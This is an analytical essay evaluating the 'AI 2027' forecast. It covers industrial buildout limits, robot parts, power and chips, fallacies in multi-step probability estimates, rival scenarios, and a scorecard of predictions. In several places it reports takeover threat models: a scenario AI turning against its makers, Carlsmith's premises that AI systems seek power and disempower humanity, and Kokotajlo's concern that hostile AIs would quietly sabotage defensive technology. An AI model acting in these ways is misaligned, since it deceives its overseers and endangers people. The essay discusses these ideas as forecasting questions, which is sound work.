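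Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Ford's Willow Run factory near Detroit was producing a B-24 bomber every hour three years after the government's request. He says *AI 2027* supposes that a superintelligence could do the same in one year. He is sceptical of this part of the scenario but says he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

| Date | Event | Months since the contract |
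|---|---|---|
| February 1941 | The Army gives Ford the contract | 0 |
| April 1941 | Building work starts | 2 |
| September 1942 | The first bomber flies | 19 |
| April 1944 | The plant makes 453 bombers in a month | 38 |

The contract date comes from Jalopnik's *Ford Once Made A Mile-Long Factory To Build Bombers*, and the next two dates come from Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives the figure for April 1944, when two shifts made a bomber about every working hour. Alexander's three years are therefore about right, and they match what William Knudsen, the car executive who helped to organise war production, expected at the time. According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, he thought it would take 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output.

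Ford had important advantages. Another company, Consolidated, had already designed the B-24 and was building it, though slowly and partly outdoors. Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated's plant in early 1941 and sketched an assembly line that night. Ford also knew how to build and staff large factories. The official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes much of the success of American aircraft production to the expansion of capacity in 1940 and 1941, before America entered the war. A robot programme in 2028 would have existing car factories, but nobody has yet designed a general-purpose robot worker or shown that one works in practice.

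Production at Willow Run started slowly. Ford's methods needed a fixed design, but the government kept changing the bomber, and each change required expensive work on the assembly line. Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wartime waste, visited twice to find out what was wrong. A superintelligence that kept inventing better robots would face the same choice between improving the design and making more of the current one. Perhaps it could plan the line so that changes cost little, or test designs in simulation before building them.

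Workers also lacked housing, and camped near the plant in such unsanitary conditions that the state police evicted them in August 1942. Robots don't need homes, but the early factories in *AI 2027* rely on human workers, who move to the zones for high pay and take instructions from the AI through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

Builders have become faster since 1941. Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from the start of construction to trial production in 8 months, less than half of Willow Run's 17. But expanding a whole industry quickly is harder than building one factory quickly. Denain and Rivière find that American output grew about 4.5-fold a year for tanks and 4.7-fold for synthetic rubber during World War II, far below 60-fold. Synthetic rubber still took four years to become a full industry. More recently, when the war in Ukraine created an urgent need for artillery shells, American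 and European output grew only 1.7-fold a year. Money and urgency clearly help, but the government's power to redirect whole industries may explain much of the wartime speed.

### Factories that copy themselves

The strongest argument for fast industrial growth doesn't depend on wartime records. Tom Davidson and his Forethought colleague Rose Hadshar made it in 2025, in an essay on what they called the industrial explosion. Once robots and factories can build one another, a shortage of workers no longer holds industry back. They describe three stages:

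1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, and the whole system of factories and robots copies itself about once a year.
3. Tiny machines build things with atomic precision, and copy themselves in days or weeks.

*When will AI transform the physical world?* by Davidson and MacAskill discusses the same stages and the case for weekly doubling. The evidence for the last stage comes largely from biology. Algae and bacteria copy themselves within hours or days, so fast copying is physically possible. But nobody has built machines that copy themselves this fast and can also make useful goods, and we can't infer from biology how long it would take to invent them.

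The second stage has better evidence. *AI 2027* points out that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 750,000 cars a year, weighing 1.5 million tons in all. If the building weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons, so the plant makes its own weight in cars in under five months.

This calculation leaves out most of what a factory needs, including the steelworks, chip factories and power stations that supply it. An economy that copied itself would have to copy those too. Weight is also a poor measure of how hard something is to make, because a ton of concrete is much easier to make than a ton of precision machinery.

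Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, deals with both problems by using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He assumes that machines do all the work and production methods otherwise stay the same, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. The calculation assumes no new science, so the objection that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't apply.

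Binder's economy grows faster than the growth formula discussed earlier suggests. With Jones and Tonetti's round numbers, an automated economy that reinvested everything would grow by 35% a year and double in a little over two years. Binder's is probably faster because it consists mostly of machinery, materials, energy and factories, whereas much of today's capital is houses, offices and roads.

Even if people still had to do one task in 20, Binder thinks production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. It would run short sooner if the remaining task needed a rare skill.

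The first doubling of total production in Binder's economy would take several years, because there are few robots today and too few machine tools to make more of them quickly. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Binder therefore supports explosive growth in general better than he supports a million robots a month by the end of 2028. But he leaves out superintelligence, which *AI 2027* relies on for its extra speed.

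The end of the scenario requires an even faster buildout. According to its notes, economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would shorten the doubling time from 20 years to about seven and a half months. At that rate, output would rise less than fourfold between the end of 2028 and early 2030, when robots and factories supposedly fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. It is hard to see how they could spread so far without something closer to Davidson and Hadshar's third stage.

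### Parts, machine tools and dexterity

Factory space seems manageable. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers and running them 40,000 to 120,000, most without highly advanced skills. A robot factory would make about as many humanoids per square foot as a car factory makes cars. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so converting about a seventh of the car industry's floor space would be enough to make a million humanoids a month.

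The parts are a bigger problem. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current yearly output of each part could supply if all of it went to humanoids, and how much that output would have to grow to build a million humanoids a month.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12 times |
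| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 10 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8 times |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million | 5 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 3 times |

Reducers are gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Making them requires precision to within micrometres, but not the clean rooms or the far finer precision of chip-making. Denain and Rivière think a large rise in demand could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. The scenario's 24-fold rise is within that range but has to happen much sooner. Highly dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Each hand in Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators, the devices that produce movement, and if other makers followed, the number of reducers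 per robot could triple.

Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids the world could be making three years later if demand surged at the end of 2027, allowing for limits on both factories and parts. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. The scenario's 12 million a year is therefore near the top of what they think possible, and the scenario reaches it two years earlier than the date they consider. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the work and that robots don't yet help to build robots, and either assumption could make their estimate too low.

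Machine tools could limit growth for longer than reducers, because it takes machine tools to make more machine tools. A factory that uses its lathes to build lathes can't also use them to make robot parts. So even with perfect planning, the first year of an industrial explosion might produce fewer robots than concentrating on robots alone would. Minerals matter less at the beginning. Binder notes that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ores would slow growth only a little, though new mines would still have to open in time.

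The robots also need to be able to do the work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have the skills to control a robot, and that clumsy hardware is less of an obstacle than it seems. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees with simple two-fingered hooks can farm and weld. These examples are good evidence that a capable operator can do a lot with clumsy hardware, but they don't show that an AI could control a robot that well as soon as it was superhuman at research.

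In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a sceptic tells Ajeya Cotra that humanoid robots are nowhere near good enough to replace people. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. This roughly matches production doubling every year from 16,000 a year, which would bring the total past 100 million after about 13 years and past a billion after about 16. That pace is slower than the recent growth of humanoids, but it would be very fast for a mature product like the robotic arm.

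### Power and chips for the AI

The AI that directs all this needs data centres, which companies have recently built much faster than factories usually go up in the West. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days. As at Willow Run, existing capacity helped. xAI used an empty appliance factory and brought in gas turbines so it didn't have to wait for a full grid connection.

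*AI 2027* forecast that AI would need 38 gigawatts of power worldwide by the end of 2026, including 33 in America, about 2.5% of the country's generating capacity. While the share is that small, AI companies can grow for a while by using spare capacity and outbidding other customers. But four more doublings would take AI to about 40% of today's American capacity, and a fifth to almost 80%. At that point the country would have to build power stations nearly as fast as data centres.

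New power stations also have to wait for a grid connection. American projects that began operating in recent years had typically applied for one about five years earlier. Much of that time goes on studies, queues and disputes over who pays for new lines, so a government could shorten it. Shortages of transformers and turbines take longer to fix, because manufacturers have to expand their factories first.

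Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips use, and one of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. A new memory factory takes years to build and equip, so for the first year or two high prices mostly determine who gets the existing chips, and they lead to many more chips only later. AI companies can afford to outbid phone and laptop makers, so a memory shortage may slow AI less than it slows phone and laptop production.

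### What a determined government could change

A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West, according to Denain and Rivière. Concrete takes as long to set in China as in the West, so most of the difference must come from permits, suppliers, experience and how people organise the work. America could remove some of these obstacles by law, as the scenario supposes, and could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. But it could not quickly copy China's clusters of robot makers and parts suppliers.

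Few of the other limits are strictly physical either. Reducers, machine tools and memory chips are scarce because companies had no reason to build more factories before the demand existed. Investment can change that, but each new factory takes time to build, and some have to wait for equipment from others. Binder thinks oil is the only natural resource that would truly run short. He estimates that if countries replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, output would take closer to two years than one to double.

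These limits are therefore a stronger objection to the dates in *AI 2027* than to very fast growth in the 2030s. They also favor governments that can direct companies. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still lead in industrial growth. China already builds faster and has a growing reducer industry.

A government can also decide against an industrial explosion. Binder thinks a general refusal would not last, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer within a few years, and "Someone would say yes." That is a good reason to expect some country to try, but a small country with no machine-tool industry would have to buy its first machines from countries that had refused the robots, and they could decline to sell.

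## Whether detailed scenarios are improbable because they have many steps

Even if every objection about chips, clinical trials and robots fails, a fast scenario could still be improbable, because it needs so many separate things to happen. In *AI 2027*, China has to steal a model, an AI has to turn against its makers, a memo has to leak and a committee has to vote to carry on regardless. A story can't be more likely than its least likely part, because every part has to happen. Each added detail that could have turned out otherwise makes the story less likely, even though detail tends to make it feel more believable.

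### The bank teller experiment

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student she majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how well a description fits Linda, not how many possibilities it covers.

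The error was hard to remove. When the plain option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of participants still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When participants were offered a $10 bet on one of the two statements, 56% of them chose the worse bet. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

Experts made this error too. Across five medical problems, an average of 91% of doctors ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the rare symptom alone. People also made the error in forecasts. Before the 1981 Wimbledon tournament, 72% of respondents thought that if Björn Borg reached the final, he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. People do much better when asked about numbers of cases instead of probabilities.

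These experiments are good evidence that readers will overrate a vivid scenario. But they can't show how likely the scenario is, since people could overrate a story that still has a fair chance of coming true.

### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, applies the point to *AI 2027* in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He mentions Linda, calls the scenario "a house of improbable longshots", and complains that *AI 2027* never estimates the longshots' individual probabilities and multiplies them. As an illustration, he supposes that the story depends on eight independent steps with a 5% chance each, which he considers generous. All eight would then happen about once in 26 billion tries. He concludes that the chance of the scenario's darker ending coming true within a decade is indistinguishable from zero.

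Marcus made up the 5% for illustration, but a scenario with many steps can be improbable even when each step is likely. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### What correlation changes

The steps in a story about AI are probably not independent, because many of them depend on the same unknown, such as how good AI becomes at research. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one where each of the ten steps has a 98% chance or one where each has a 62% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all ten happen is

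½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 41%

This is nearly four times the figure for independent steps, and almost all of it comes from the favourable world. When early steps happen, later ones also become more likely. Once the first five have happened, we are probably in the favourable world, and the chance that the other five follow is 83%, compared with 33% if the steps were independent.

Marcus's figure is even more sensitive to the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI research takes off, in which case each of his eight steps has a 90% chance, and that otherwise each has a chance of about 0.5%. Each step still has about a 5% chance overall, but the chance of all eight happening is about 1 in 46. That is still unlikely, but more than 500 million times as likely as he calculated.

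Correlation between steps can also lower a scenario's probability. A dramatic advance might frighten governments into stopping research, so that success in the early steps makes the later ones less likely. If we know only that each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten could be anything from 0 to 80%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of steps in this way usually gives an answer that is far too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* gives his main example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, which made his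 overall chance at most about 2%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures would then have implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets implied 75%. According to the entry, a low forecast in 2015 may still have been reasonable. The more likely error was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each remaining stage.

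Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account of what goes wrong:

- *Failing to condition on earlier steps.* Each probability should assume that all the previous steps have happened. Even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one. To judge the last step of *AI 2027*, for example, a reader has to imagine a world in which AI already does AI research better than any person.
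- *Reluctance to assign high probabilities.* People prefer moderate figures. Someone who never goes above 90% can give six nearly certain steps at most a 53% chance of all happening, and twenty such steps at most 12%. A sceptic can lower the total further by listing more steps.
- *Ignoring other routes to the same end.* In *AI 2027*, the theft of a model tightens the race with China, but a Chinese company might also catch up by itself. If the theft has a 40% chance and catching up has an independent 50% chance, the race tightens 70% of the time.

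Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method at all.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most fully worked dispute over such a calculation is about how dangerous AI is, not how fast it will arrive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It splits the claim into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Nate Soares of MIRI replied with his own quick figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

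| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% |
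| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith treated his figures as uncertain. Using low and high estimates for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also discussed the biases that Yudkowsky describes. When he tried a version with only three premises, it again came to about 5%, but this was a weak check because he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

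Soares suspects that the method produced Carlsmith's 5%. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain put each premise near 50%. Six premises then give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares noticed the same effect in his own estimates, which came to 77% with three premises, eight points higher than with six. He thinks even 77% is too low.

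As a remedy, he suggests also breaking the opposite conclusion into steps. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take safety seriously. Someone might cautiously give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which conclusion is broken into steps.

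Carlsmith answered that this works only if survival requires all three conditions, and it may not. For instance, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. He thinks arguments differ in how many separate things they need to be true, and that a good breakdown reflects this. Being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after you win the lottery, does require several unlikely events. He thinks an overly specific forecast of how a technology will develop over the next five years is "more subtly like this". *AI 2027*, as a story, fits this description.

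Most of the gap between Carlsmith's total of 5% and Soares's 69% comes from the premises about building safe systems and about humanity losing control. With Soares's figures for those two alone, Carlsmith's total would rise to 27%. The breakdown helped to locate these disagreements about AI and how society would respond, which the totals alone would not have done.

Soares's remedy also applies to confident forecasts of slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. If each year brought an independent 2% chance of a breakthrough that ended this advantage, their forecast would have a 36% chance of holding. The yearly chances are surely correlated too, but a slow future also depends on many things going a certain way.

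### When splitting a forecast helps

Multiplying steps is not a fallacy in itself. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

A low probability reached by multiplying the probabilities of each step can be wrong only if some steps were unnecessary or some probabilities were poorly estimated. A critic who alleges a "multiple-stage fallacy" without saying which of these errors occurred has not answered the argument, and could dismiss any estimate broken into steps the same way.

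Kaufman felt that this had happened to him. Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had gone well, that he saw only one realistic route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to imagine a surprise fully enough. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, which he said works much better than guessing the total. He added that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. People who predict superintelligence within a few years are particularly at risk of that mistake.

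*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, claims that the method systematically gives answers that are too low. There is little evidence for or against this. Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky had offered two examples, and nobody yet knows whether one of them, cryonics, will work. A proper test would compare many such forecasts with what happened.

Splitting an outcome can also make it look too likely. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people generally give an outcome a higher probability when its description lists different ways it could happen. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" tends to seem more likely than "death from an accident", though they mean the same thing. The effect isn't universal, because *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, also reports cases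 where people's probabilities added up to too little.

Marcus's longshots all have to happen, and a long list of required steps tends to push an estimate down. Support theory is about alternatives, any one of which would be enough, and a long list of those tends to push an estimate up. For example, a supporter of fast timelines who thinks of ten independent routes to superintelligence and gives each a 10% chance ends up with a 65% chance that at least one works.

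### The exact story, the kind of outcome and the date

A scenario may predict an exact sequence of events, a kind of outcome, or the date by which that outcome will arrive. The objection defeats predictions of an exact sequence, and *AI 2027* doesn't dispute that. Lifland roughly estimates a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would have the particular goals it has in the story, which limits the whole plot to a 20% chance at most, even before accounting for the theft, the leak or the vote.

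The objection about many steps is much weaker against the general outcome, in which AI automates research and superintelligence follows within a few years. Many different stories end this way, so the outcome is at least as likely as any one of them. It doesn't require a theft, a leak or a vote. The objection applies only to the steps every version needs: AI can take over research, the speed-up lasts long enough, and nobody stops it. These steps are few and closely connected, so a critic has to show that at least one of them is unlikely.

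Marcus makes some arguments of this sort, and they are better than his multiplication of probabilities. He objects that the scenario omits any explanation of how its developers build each new agent. He also argues that developers can generate reliable training data in mathematics, but nobody knows how to do so for questions such as what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

Carlsmith raises a doubt that doesn't depend on the number of steps. His own argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. This doubt counts somewhat against the general kind of outcome as well as the specific scenario, but it doesn't indicate what would happen instead.

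A scenario's date is vulnerable because delays add up. Suppose each of four consecutive steps has a 75% chance of taking three months and a 25% chance of taking two years. If every step takes its most likely time, the scenario takes a year. But if the delays are independent, that happens only 32% of the time, and the median is two years and nine months. A scenario in which each step goes the most likely way is therefore faster than the typical outcome. Marcus makes this point when he says that one late step would push back the whole timeline. Elsewhere he makes the much stronger claim that one missing step would make the entire scenario fail, which is true only if nothing else could take that step's place.

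Inference Magazine's reviewer of *AI 2027* agrees that companies will be able to automate AI research but doesn't accept the scenario's date, and thinks a superhuman coder could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035. The review quotes one of the scenario's authors calling it "conservative" because trends continue and nobody does anything insane, but a forecast that assumes nothing goes wrong is not cautious about timing. The reviewer also points out that a concrete story can't show its authors' uncertainty. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for the time needed to make the coder cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years.

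### What a scenario is for

*AI 2027* compares its task to predicting how a world war in 2027 would go. It says the attempt is still worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to play out a conflict over Taiwan. Working through the whole sequence makes forecasters notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. It also commits them to specific claims that other people can dispute now and check later. A scenario doesn't have to be probable to be useful in these ways. For example, a war game can reveal that an army would run out of fuel even if the war never happens.

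Marcus guesses that the authors chose one nightmare and set out to make it vivid. They say they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, without aiming for any particular ending. Writing forwards encourages them to base each step on the earlier ones, but it doesn't produce a probability for the result.

Readers may supply one anyway, especially as the authors call the scenario their "best guess". Marcus thinks its appendix on superhuman coding is thoughtful, but notes that only one of the forecasts there gives even a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027. Someone who reads only the story won't see that. He also fears that vivid stories about imminent AGI help AI companies raise money and encourage hawks in America and China, which would speed up the race the authors want to slow down. He doesn't measure this effect, but it would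 depend on how likely the story feels to readers, even if the authors know it is improbable.

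## Rival scenarios and how each side's predictions have fared

Scott Alexander hoped that readers who disagreed with *AI 2027* would write their own versions. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to, but several others have published alternatives. As of late 2026, enough of the predicted dates have passed to check some claims from every side.

### A plateau instead of a takeoff

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, by the programmer Lunt (2025), contains the most detailed list of opposing predictions, with more than 20 for the end of 2027. Lunt predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself, that most coders and AI researchers will still outperform it, and that people will broadly agree that large language models have reached a plateau.

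Lunt believes this because, in Lunt's view, language models have improved only at shallow thinking, which is recall and step-by-step processing, and not at deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. Lunt attributes this to their design. GPT-3 had 96 layers but was up to 49,152 units wide, so it could take few steps in a row for each word and had plenty of room to memorise patterns instead of learning general principles. Letting a model write out its reasoning helps, but Lunt compares this to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and has only the words written so far. The comparison overstates the memory loss, because a model can also use internal values it computed for earlier words.

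Lunt also examined how *AI 2027* got from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. Its forecasters assigned probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30% to four possibilities for that step. Lunt suspects the figures are so close to 25% because people who know almost nothing give each option similar odds. This is a fair criticism of the forecast's precision, but it doesn't support a plateau. Lunt writes that the step might take no time or centuries, and that much uncertainty leaves a fast takeoff possible.

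In a comment on Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Eli Lifland agreed with most of the predictions as a median forecast. The scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so most of Lunt's predictions could come true without Lifland being far wrong.

### Defences that improve as well

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also expects slower progress. He notes that if the length of task AI can do alone keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach a whole human career in the mid-2030s. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. Buterin objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029.

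Buterin's main example is the biological attack that kills almost everyone in 2030. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He argues that if the leading AI could turn forests into factories by 2030, its rivals could install air filters by then. He adds that these defences work only if the leading AI doesn't control local security, can't hack every defence at once and hasn't persuaded people that they need no protection.

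Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the best defensive technology would come from the same hostile AIs, which could quietly neglect whatever threatened their plans. He feared that friendly AIs six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson answered in the comments that a six-month lead may matter little if physical infrastructure takes years to build. Slow construction is usually raised against the scenario's economics, but in that case it would also make the scenario's catastrophe less likely.

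Kokotajlo said he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during an intelligence explosion and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. So far the race has been that close. *AI 2027* put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but its authors now estimate a gap of at most two months between the top American companies. The gap could widen once one company automates its research.

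### Slower by choice

The *AI 2027* team has also written a slower scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which America and China agree to prevent runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the scenario is a proposal, not a prediction. Even this slowdown would look extremely fast to Narayanan and Kapoor, because only 8% of Americans in it are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

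FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines forecast, described how progress could be delayed without a treaty. According to Longterm Wiki, it expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. It thought most AI companies would prioritize consumer products over speeding up their own research, with Anthropic the only clear exception. That prediction about companies' priorities has fared poorly, since OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" and aims to automate a full researcher by March 2028.

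### The investors' version

The dispute reached the stock market in February 2026, when Citrini Research, which sells investment analysis, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI agents, the workers spend less, and companies that lose sales cut costs by buying more AI. By then, unemployment has passed 10% and American share prices have fallen by more than a third. Citrini presented the scenario as a thought exercise.

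The trading firm Citadel Securities answered within days. It argued that technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as costs rise and the easy uses run out. It saw little sign of a sudden rise in daily use of AI at work, and noted that job advertisements for software engineers were increasing. It added that if companies tried to automate everything at once, computing power would become more expensive, and people would remain cheaper for some tasks.

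Cost is a real limit on Citrini's spiral. The S-curve argument is weaker, because nearly every technology's curve looks flat at first, and the shape doesn't show when the steep part will begin or how steep it will be. Both firms earn money from investors, so neither document is disinterested. Employment data up to August 2026 favoured Citadel, since the Stanford researchers who track young workers found no widespread displacement, although Citrini's crisis is set in 2028.

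### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

The 65% figure for *AI 2027* comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each quantity, the team divided actual progress by the progress the scenario predicted. It then averaged by category, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%.

The team converts a pace into dates by dividing the scenario's time spans by it. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21/0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. By the same calculation, the end of 2027 becomes mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method assumes that events will follow the scenario at a different speed. Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 won't show whether the scenario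 is right about what happens after AI automates coding.

Individual predictions also varied widely in accuracy around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical forecast from the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

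The lowest mark, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. Steve Newman, writing on Second Thoughts, first took this to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo and Lifland corrected him in the comments, explaining that most of the shortfall arose because they had lowered their estimate of the starting speed-up. Suppose they had thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.5 times by the end of the year, but now think it rose from 1.1 to 1.33. Measured from the old starting point, that is 15% of the predicted gain, though the actual rise of 0.23 was slightly larger than the predicted 0.2.

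This mark may already be out of date. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Cotra interprets METR's assessment as implying that AI already makes it 2 to 3 times as fast at Anthropic. If she is right, one company has met the prediction that looked worst in February. Much of METR's evidence is secret, however.

In August, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would put an automated coder in mid-2027. The new estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the team dropped older predictions, including those for 2025 benchmark scores, which had fared badly. The team also listed new misses, including China's merger of its AI projects, which the scenario places in mid-2026 and of which the team has seen no sign. AI companies'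 security is worse than predicted, and a survey shows no increase in how important the public thinks AI is.

The forecasts have moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. On 10 November 2026, the team published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It is reasonable to revise a forecast as evidence arrives, but swings of this size within a year suggest that the next could be large too. Since August, the forecasts have also been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by deliberate pauses like OpenAI's would not count against them.

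Other fast forecasts have mixed records. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions on track, one wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. Some enthusiasts did much worse. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.

### Forecasting and persuasion

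Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that researchers can test directly. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

People still forecast better than AI, but their lead is shrinking. In the summer 2025 cup run by Metaculus, a site that holds forecasting contests on real events, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants. The cup ranks entrants by points over dozens of questions, which also rewards frequent updating, and a machine can update without tiring. In separate contests up to mid-2025, Metaculus compared the best bots with a panel of professional forecasters, and the professionals won each time. The panel is closer to the team in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction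 than the cup's entrants are, but those results are more than a year old.

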